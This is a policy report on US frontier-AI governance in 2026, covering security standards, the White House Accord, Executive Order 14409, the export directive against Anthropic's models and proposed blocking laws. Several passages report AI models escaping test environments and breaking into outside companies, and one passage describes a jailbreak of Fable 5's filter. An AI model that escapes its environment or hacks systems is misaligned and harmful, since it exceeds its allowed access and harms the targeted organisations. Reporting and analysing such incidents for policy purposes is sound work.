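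High fixed costs favour large firms. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told the US government that its security rules made it hard to start doing defence work, and some small companies stopped doing it. Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model can pay for guards and auditors, so the cost probably matters less at the frontier. It would matter more to a smaller developer trying to catch up, which might have to build a shielded data centre before it had any revenue.

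Companies publish little about their security, so Mitch and colleagues could not tell from their comparison which set of rules protected its industry best. They could see who complied, but a company can comply with weak rules and still be insecure.

### Four ways to enforce a standard

Mitch and colleagues set out four models for AI developers. Each is a detailed sketch rather than a proposal that anyone has adopted.

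#### Rules that the government enforces

Congress would pass a law turning CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would make the main decisions. Every covered developer would register its models, and the regulator would place them in tiers by how much computing was used to train them. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations would face the strictest rules, while those trained with fewer than 10^23 would need only basic measures, which their developers could certify themselves.

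A developer in the top tier would submit a security plan, admit inspectors, report serious incidents within 72 hours and send a security report every quarter. Teams from the NSA or CISA could attack its systems as a test. Employees could report violations in confidence.

A developer that failed an inspection would have a deadline for repairs, perhaps 30 days for critical faults and 90 for moderate ones. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it, publish its failure, or suspend the training or use of its models. For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. Thirty days of violation would cost about $160 million. In the earlier invented example, a month's delay to a new model cost Anthropic about $570 million. A developer in that position would save money by paying the fine, so the main deterrent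 would be the regulator's power to suspend its work.

The tiers would also become outdated. If training methods keep improving at their past pace, two years from now a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with an eighth as much computation, which would place the new model in the middle tier. The board could lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more developers, including smaller ones.

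#### Authorisation for federal suppliers

The White House budget office would require secure development of any AI that federal agencies buy. It would apply this requirement through FedRAMP, the existing programme that approves cloud services for government. Officials would first decide how much harm a compromised model could do in its intended use. An accredited outside assessor would then test the developer's security, and the developer would submit a plan. If officials approved the plan, the developer could sell to agencies for a set period, such as two years. During that period, it would have to report incidents and scan its systems for flaws.

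A model for personnel records would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3, one for police or transport data SL4, and one for top-secret intelligence SL5. No developer has shown it can provide the protection that a sale to the intelligence agencies would require. Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced rules to aim lower, for roughly SL3 and SL4.

The only penalty for not complying is losing government business. That may be enough for a company that depends on defence contracts, but a developer that earns nearly all its money from private customers could decline to take part. Delays could also undermine this approach. FedRAMP has been slow to approve cloud services, and some agencies have used unapproved ones in the meantime.

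#### An industry consortium that certifies

Developers would create a body with separate committees to write the standard, accredit auditors, decide on certificates and settle disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the body's decisions. An independent auditor would check each member, and the public could look up who held a certificate. If a member failed to repair a fault, the body could withdraw its certificate and publish the reasons.

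A consortium's members know their own systems better than officials do, and could revise the standard quickly. They would also be more likely to follow rules they had helped to write. But the consortium may lose members if it sets strict rules, and may lose them faster if it publishes their failures. So it would tend to choose rules that its most reluctant important member could accept.

#### Self-regulation with government help

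Developers would still choose their own protections. Officials would share threat intelligence, help NIST write standards, test developers' systems by attacking them on request, and help vet employees. This model would address some gaps in the SL5 Standard, because the government can investigate people in ways a company can't. It offers no remedy if a developer refuses the help.

| Model | Heaviest penalty | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
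|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced rules | Fines and suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal suppliers | Loss of federal sales | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with help | None | Low | Low | Low |

The last three columns give the judgements of Mitch and colleagues. Their choice between the models depends mainly on how much harm a stolen AI model could do. A developer already has good reason to pay for protection if the harm would fall mostly on itself, as when a rival copies its product. It has too little reason if the harm would fall on the public, and competition makes this worse because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that doesn't. A common standard removes this disadvantage if every company trusts that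 its rivals are following it too, but not against developers in countries without the standard.

Congress could also combine these approaches by requiring a certificate for the most capable AI models and letting an industry body write the technical details, much as the electricity industry writes security rules that federal regulators approve and enforce.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company that trains or sells frontier models agreed to have four layers of control:

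1. Measures that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including with cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these measures work and makes sure that someone repairs the faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the measures again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and oversees the repairs.

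The Accord is mainly about what models do. None of its four layers mentions protecting the weights from theft, so a company could satisfy the Accord and still leave its weights where a bribed engineer could steal them. The Accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got out of their test environments. The two aims do overlap, because a limit on outgoing data that stops a spy from copying the weights can also stop a model from sending out a copy of itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect most defences against spies to help against misbehaving models.

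The Accord also leaves much of the auditor's job undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants follow common rules and can lose their licences. An "auditor" and an "evaluator" may also have different jobs, with the first checking whether staff follow the company's procedures and the second testing the model.

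The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so the Accord does not directly bind some of the companies whose machines run frontier models.

#### The deadlines of 3 December

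On 3 December, officials met representatives of the companies and agreed on dates, as CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

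The companies had four weeks to find an auditor, who would arrive up to a month before the company had to finish the standards it would be audited against. One advantage of hiring early is that the auditor can warn the company if a planned standard is too vague to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related problem with OpenAI's published federal framework. The framework is written as a list of duties, but some of them, including third-party audits, can work only after other steps that it doesn't state.

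Each company also writes its own standards, so six companies could all pass their audits with six different levels of protection. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards, which could turn the Accord into something like the consortium that Mitch and colleagues describe. For now, the Accord lacks the consortium's common rules, accredited auditors and public register.

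#### What happens to a company that misses a date?

The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and the December statement, as CNA reported it, includes no penalty for missing a date. Companies promised only to aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January, so a company that missed that date would not have broken its promise.

A company that missed a deadline could still suffer, since reporters would probably notice, competitors would point it out, and federal agencies might buy less from it. Investors or customers could sue a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but only over the false claim. These pressures work best when failure is easy to see. Outsiders can find out whether a company has named an auditor, but they can't tell whether the auditor saw the most important systems or whether anyone fixed what it found.

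The best argument for the Accord is speed. If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors about three months after signing. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord's approach as light regulation that relies on companies to police themselves, but the Accord's text does not rule out making its measures law later.

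The American electricity industry followed that path. Power companies created a body to set voluntary reliability standards after a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Some companies did not fully comply, and the body asked Congress for authority to enforce the standards. Congress granted it in 2005, but only after the largest blackout in the grid's history two years earlier. The voluntary period gave the industry time to work out usable rules, but it lasted nearly four decades.

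## What happened when the US government controlled access in 2026?

Three months before the Accord, the Trump administration used export law to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Only ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order that promised a voluntary approach.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 would have required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted most transfers to companies based in 18 allied countries, and it would not have restricted foreign customers' use of hosted models.

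In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Officials said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries outside the favoured group. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

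### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up a review with four parts:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".
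2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access.

Developers can decline all of this. The section also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new models.

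The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe it as a delay before public release. The public must also wait while only the partners have access, and the order sets no limit on how long that can last. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner.

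The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Officials also had to pay for the work from existing budgets.

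*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls it significant that an intelligence agency, the NSA, leads the evaluation of commercial products. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost any other organisation, which is a good reason to choose it. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it benefits when some software flaws stay unrepaired.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST their major models before and after release. The order added the secret threshold and let officials help choose the first users.

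### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less filtered Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Some reports confuse Mythos 5 with Fable 5 or with Mythos Preview, the April model. For example, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* wrongly describes the government as removing public access to Mythos, which was never available to the public.

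Anthropic says the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's filters before the launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that it expected people to find narrower ones.

Researchers at Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, then found a way past one of the filters. According to Mayer Brown, a US company took such a finding to senior officials. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick cited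 laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence, but did not explain why they applied to these models.

The licence requirement depended on a person's nationality, not their location. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking connections from abroad. It would have had to check the nationality of every user, even those who reached Fable 5 through another company's software. It couldn't do that, so it switched both models off for everyone.

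#### How serious was the flaw?

According to Anthropic, officials gave it only verbal evidence. It believed they were worried about a technique that got Fable 5 to do a kind of security work its filters normally block. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any such technique.

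Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes a more serious problem, a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its evidence. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. This makes Anthropic's account somewhat more credible, but it doesn't settle which account is right.

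A ban on foreigners is also an odd response to a faulty filter, because an American criminal can use the same trick. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, it could have kept selling the unrepaired model to every American. Hoefer mentions a better explanation for the ban, that officials feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might distil it. That report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Officials may simply have used export law, which only covers foreigners, because it was the quickest legal tool they had.

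#### The staged return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back. The letter did not cover Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

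The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to counter the technique in Amazon's report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

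A scale like this could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government were arguing about whether a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product. They had no agreed way to measure how narrow it was.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had already shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and at their request it released the models only to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media because the company had been planning an open launch.

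OpenAI complied, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited one.

It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. RANE describes them as vetted by the federal government, and PYMNTS as approved by the administration. The White House denied reports in July that it had chosen who got access. OpenAI may have written the list and officials may have raised no objection, so each side could honestly describe the choice differently. But a developer that needs officials' goodwill to launch its product will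 probably leave out any partner they seem to dislike, even if they never formally reject one.

### A framework the public cannot read

The executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

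Some large companies have read the administration's AI review framework. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published. A small developer that hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether its next model will need a review, so it can't plan a launch date as confidently as OpenAI or Google can.

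The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing with Britain's AISI, for example, would remove one of the best independent checks on American models. There was still no sign of publication by early December. Officials met the companies on 3 December, but the White House statement that CNA reported dealt with the Accord, a separate agreement.

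The government has not published a list of models reviewed under the framework. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 reached users before the framework was final. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, but the public can't tell whether the NSA counted them as covered or how long any review took. The closest public evidence that the government and developers jointly choose who gets access is Anthropic's October rule that it will review applications for Specialized Access, its highest tier, with the government.

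Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models to do badly on them and avoid a review, and foreign agencies could learn which abilities most worry the NSA. But this reason doesn't apply to the procedure, because the government could publish who decides, how long the decision takes and how a developer can contest it without revealing any questions.

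### Did the government have the legal power?

Just before the directive, a mandatory system seemed unlikely. Just Security argued that the administration would need a statute to require permits for AI models, that the executive order cited none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to require them without one. The Commerce Department then relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

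Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter. The act lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule.

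Mayer Brown's lawyers call the use of these powers novel and identify several weak points:

- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter doesn't identify that item.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. These opinions were still on its website in June 2026.
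- A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. Congress would hardly need to pass it if the department already had that power.
- The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the directive applied to every foreigner, whether in Beijing or Toronto.

The government could reply that Congress created the power over emerging technologies to cover products that older rules hadn't foreseen. A model that writes exploits on request also gives customers something closer to weapons know-how than an online spreadsheet does. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. That concern would support a ban on users in China or Russia much better than a ban on Anthropic's own Canadian engineers.

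No court has decided whether the department had the power to issue the directive. Legion, the legal technology company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel it, arguing partly that it went beyond the department's powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the firm that represented Legion, confirms that the company dropped the case once access returned. The department could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer would know no more about its rights than Anthropic did.

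Hoefer warns that each improvised decision becomes a precedent, and that these precedents can add up to a rule nobody proposed or debated. Mayer Brown suggests that the department instead use existing law to publish a temporary export category specifying the technical abilities it is worried about. Every developer could then check its models against the same description.

### Is this a licensing system?

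The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says that the government now runs a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its argument relies on the order of events. On 2 June, the executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks after that, officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch. OpenAI agreed, knowing what had happened to Anthropic, and waited for clearance before launching broadly. Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article on the unpublished framework, so the two are not independent. However, Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly described a "shadow AI policy" that officials make company by company, without clear rules.

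| | Plan in the executive order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Voluntary review | Directive backed by penalties | Request |
| When officials stepped in | Before release to partners | Three days after release | Before release |
| First users | Partners chosen jointly | Over 100 approved US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | A small group known to officials |
| Wait for general access | No stated limit | 18 days | 12 days until clearance |
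| Published criteria | None | None | None |

Defenders of the administration can point out that the directive did not violate the executive order. The order's clause against licensing limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. No law requires developers to submit models for review. Two cases in one month, both resolved within three weeks, are also weak evidence of a permanent system.

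But a system can work like licensing without a legal duty to apply, depending on what developers expect to happen if they refuse. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had resisted. If officials asked before they sent the directive, other developers would reasonably conclude that refusing a request can lead to an order. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the review could become something companies feel they have to follow.

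The charge is strongest for June and July, when officials held up two developers' best models. It is harder to judge for the months since, because outsiders can't see whether the government has delayed or refused anything. In some ways developers would be better off with an ordinary licence, because applicants can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to Biden, described the current arrangement to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed the administration for not hiring the necessary experts in advance.

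### The fear of retaliation

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the government. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Conner argues that this history leaves little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. He writes that under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company's release to help a competitor. He doesn't claim that either has happened.

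Several facts count against retaliation as the main reason for the June directive. The complaint came from outside the government, and Amazon, as a shareholder, had no obvious reason to want Anthropic punished. Officials also restricted OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Defense Department. They let Anthropic's models return in less than three weeks, though the company had not yet listed its shares and a longer ban would have hurt it badly. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

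The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, giving Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI only a request. This could reflect hostility, but it could also be because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, or because Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right. It would have been much easier to tell if the government's letter to Anthropic had given reasons, because a court could have compared them with how officials treated other models with the same weakness.

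### What officials say in their defence

The administration argues that it acted on a real danger while keeping regulation light. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the executive order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Officials defended the directive by citing the risk that hostile actors would get past Fable 5's safeguards. When the directive ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

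The best argument for acting first and explaining later is that officials could not know on 12 June how bad the flaw was. If Amazon's technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, each day of general access might have let attackers find vulnerabilities in thousands of systems. A successful attack on a hospital can't be reversed, unlike switching off a hosted model for 18 days. This is a good reason to pause access for a few days while experts examine the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold that evidence from Anthropic, whose engineers were best able to check it and repair the filter.

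### What security did the public gain?

The clearest result is the new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and researchers from CAISI tested it. But if Anthropic is right that the technique exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work, blocking it prevented little harm. The figure also covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others. And the classifier made Fable 5 worse for honest users because it flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, as Anthropic admitted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

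The shutdown may have interrupted some attacks or attempts to copy a model. White House officials later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which nobody could do while the model was off. But no official has published evidence that the shutdown stopped an attack or a theft. It could have made security worse overall, because attackers still had GPT-5.5 and every open-weight model, while defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

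The 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited release and its clearance gave the trusted partners a short head start. In the earlier invented example, just finding a flaw took 30 days. Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported what the partners found or repaired. The delay is easier to justify as time for officials to test the model, but they have not published any test results.

Earlier government testing may be the most lasting gain, since officials who already know a model are less likely to panic when someone reports a flaw in it. But the government had helped test Fable 5's filters before its launch, and still ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users three days after the launch. Testing by one agency doesn't help much if another can act on a new report without consulting it. The Congressional Research Service adds that reviews gather sensitive information about many developers' models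 on federal systems, which gives spies another place to steal that information from.

Controlling releases also does not prevent a model from causing harm before its release. In 2026, several developers' models broke out of their test environments while only the developers' staff and contractors were using them. Under the executive order, a developer can wait until a model is almost ready for its first partners before showing it to the government. By then, the developer may have been running it internally for months.

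## Should the law let a government block a model?

In 2026 US officials could invite a developer to a voluntary review, or stretch export law to cover a model, as they did in June. Congress could instead pass a law specifying when officials may block a model's release or a developer's internal use of it, and what they must prove first. The European Union already has a law that covers releases.

A developer that needs a licence has to wait for officials to approve it. If officials only have the power to block, the developer can go ahead unless they object, so a slow or understaffed agency lets models through instead of holding them up. Critics of the American proposals often argue that a power to block would work like a licensing requirement in practice.

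### Anthropic's draft bill and the alternatives

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). By October the company was showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill based on these ideas, and Politico then published the draft.

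Anthropic's draft bill would make a model hard to block. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

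Suppose an outside evaluator finds on a Monday that a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus. If the evaluator considers the risk imminent, it has until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department. The department's lawyers then have to convince a judge that the danger is close, even if they know of no one who plans to use the advice. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on the scale the draft requires. A judge could act before such harm occurred, but would have no earlier case for comparison.

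The main alternative in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim compared the two bills and complained that Anthropic's draft makes a model much harder to block. He also objected that it sets no standards for the evaluators, who can certify themselves.

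Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require more incident reporting, and audits of developers that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Other proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft by Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar on catastrophic risks.

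The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power over releases than Anthropic's draft would give a judge. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without having to predict a number of deaths. The article calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. Before making a request, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and make any promises from those talks binding.

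This power covers only the European market, so the Commission can't prevent an American developer from selling the same model at home. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

### The statements of 30 November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more than his company's draft bill contains. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and the general pace of progress.

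Under Amodei's proposal, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposes no figures for them.

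The most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a better model, which then builds another. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop the next one, so that people have time to study it. An agency could extend the period, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic already makes its new models wait 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

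Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, but the October draft would override some state laws. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part of the draft. The essay may describe the law Amodei would like, and the draft the law Anthropic thought could get through Congress. Members of Congress will need to know which version Anthropic would lobby for.

The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The statement proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

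OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A score of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice between 10 equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it could miss dangerous skills. GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but if it improved through post-training alone, as Z.ai says, its ability to predict ordinary text may hardly have changed.

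OpenAI doesn't name anyone to enforce these limits. Its statement calls for "shared standards" among developers and says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Those details include whether a government could block a model.

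| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's outline | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials could stop | Release or use | Release, training or internal use | Supply on the EU market |
| Trigger | Risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold passed without matching safeguards | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
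| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A regulator | The European Commission |
| Proof | The risk is foreseeable and imminent | Results of mandatory tests, with no figures yet | No fixed standard |
| Time limit | None reported | 60 to 90 days, extendable, for self-improvement; otherwise left open | None fixed |
| Appeal | Higher federal courts | Left open | EU courts |

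### Harm before a model has customers

Limiting who can buy a model does not prevent harm the model causes while its developer is still testing it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. All were break-ins that happened during tests, and no customer was involved. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, and Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August, Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

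Developers also use their best models for research, so if a model's most dangerous use is to build a stronger model, that use may never involve a customer. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI's help.

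The break-ins support rules on testing more than a power to block models. Meta blamed a testing contractor's mistake, which gave its model internet access. A rule requiring developers to cut off that access and check that it stayed off would address this mistake. Blocking the model would also end the risk, but it would stop the tests that reveal what the model can do. A power to block makes more sense when a developer keeps having such accidents or refuses to fix their cause.

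Officials also can't stop internal use that they don't know about. Google disclosed its break-ins about four months after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. A power to block internal use would therefore depend on requiring developers to report incidents, or on having evaluators inside the company. If the law exempted safety research, as Amodei suggests, people could still disagree about what qualifies, because an experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful for building the next model.

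### The case for a written power

The review that President Trump set up in June is voluntary, and the developer that officials most need to stop may be the least willing to take part. A single careless developer could harm people who have never used its products. Amodei makes the same argument and compares AI with aviation and medicines, where companies can't opt out of the rules.

A law that bound every developer would also put cautious developers at less of a disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards.

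Supporters also want to replace improvised orders with a written procedure. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the June directive was "disproportionate" and that the same approach could stop every developer from releasing new models. Two opponents of AI regulation, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, also criticised the directive in an article described in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). Both work at free-market think tanks and often disagree with Anthropic about policy. They did not call for a new law, but they objected to the kind of improvisation that a written procedure would limit.

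The framework for the June review is not public. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. A statute would be public, so a developer could read the test for blocking a model before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

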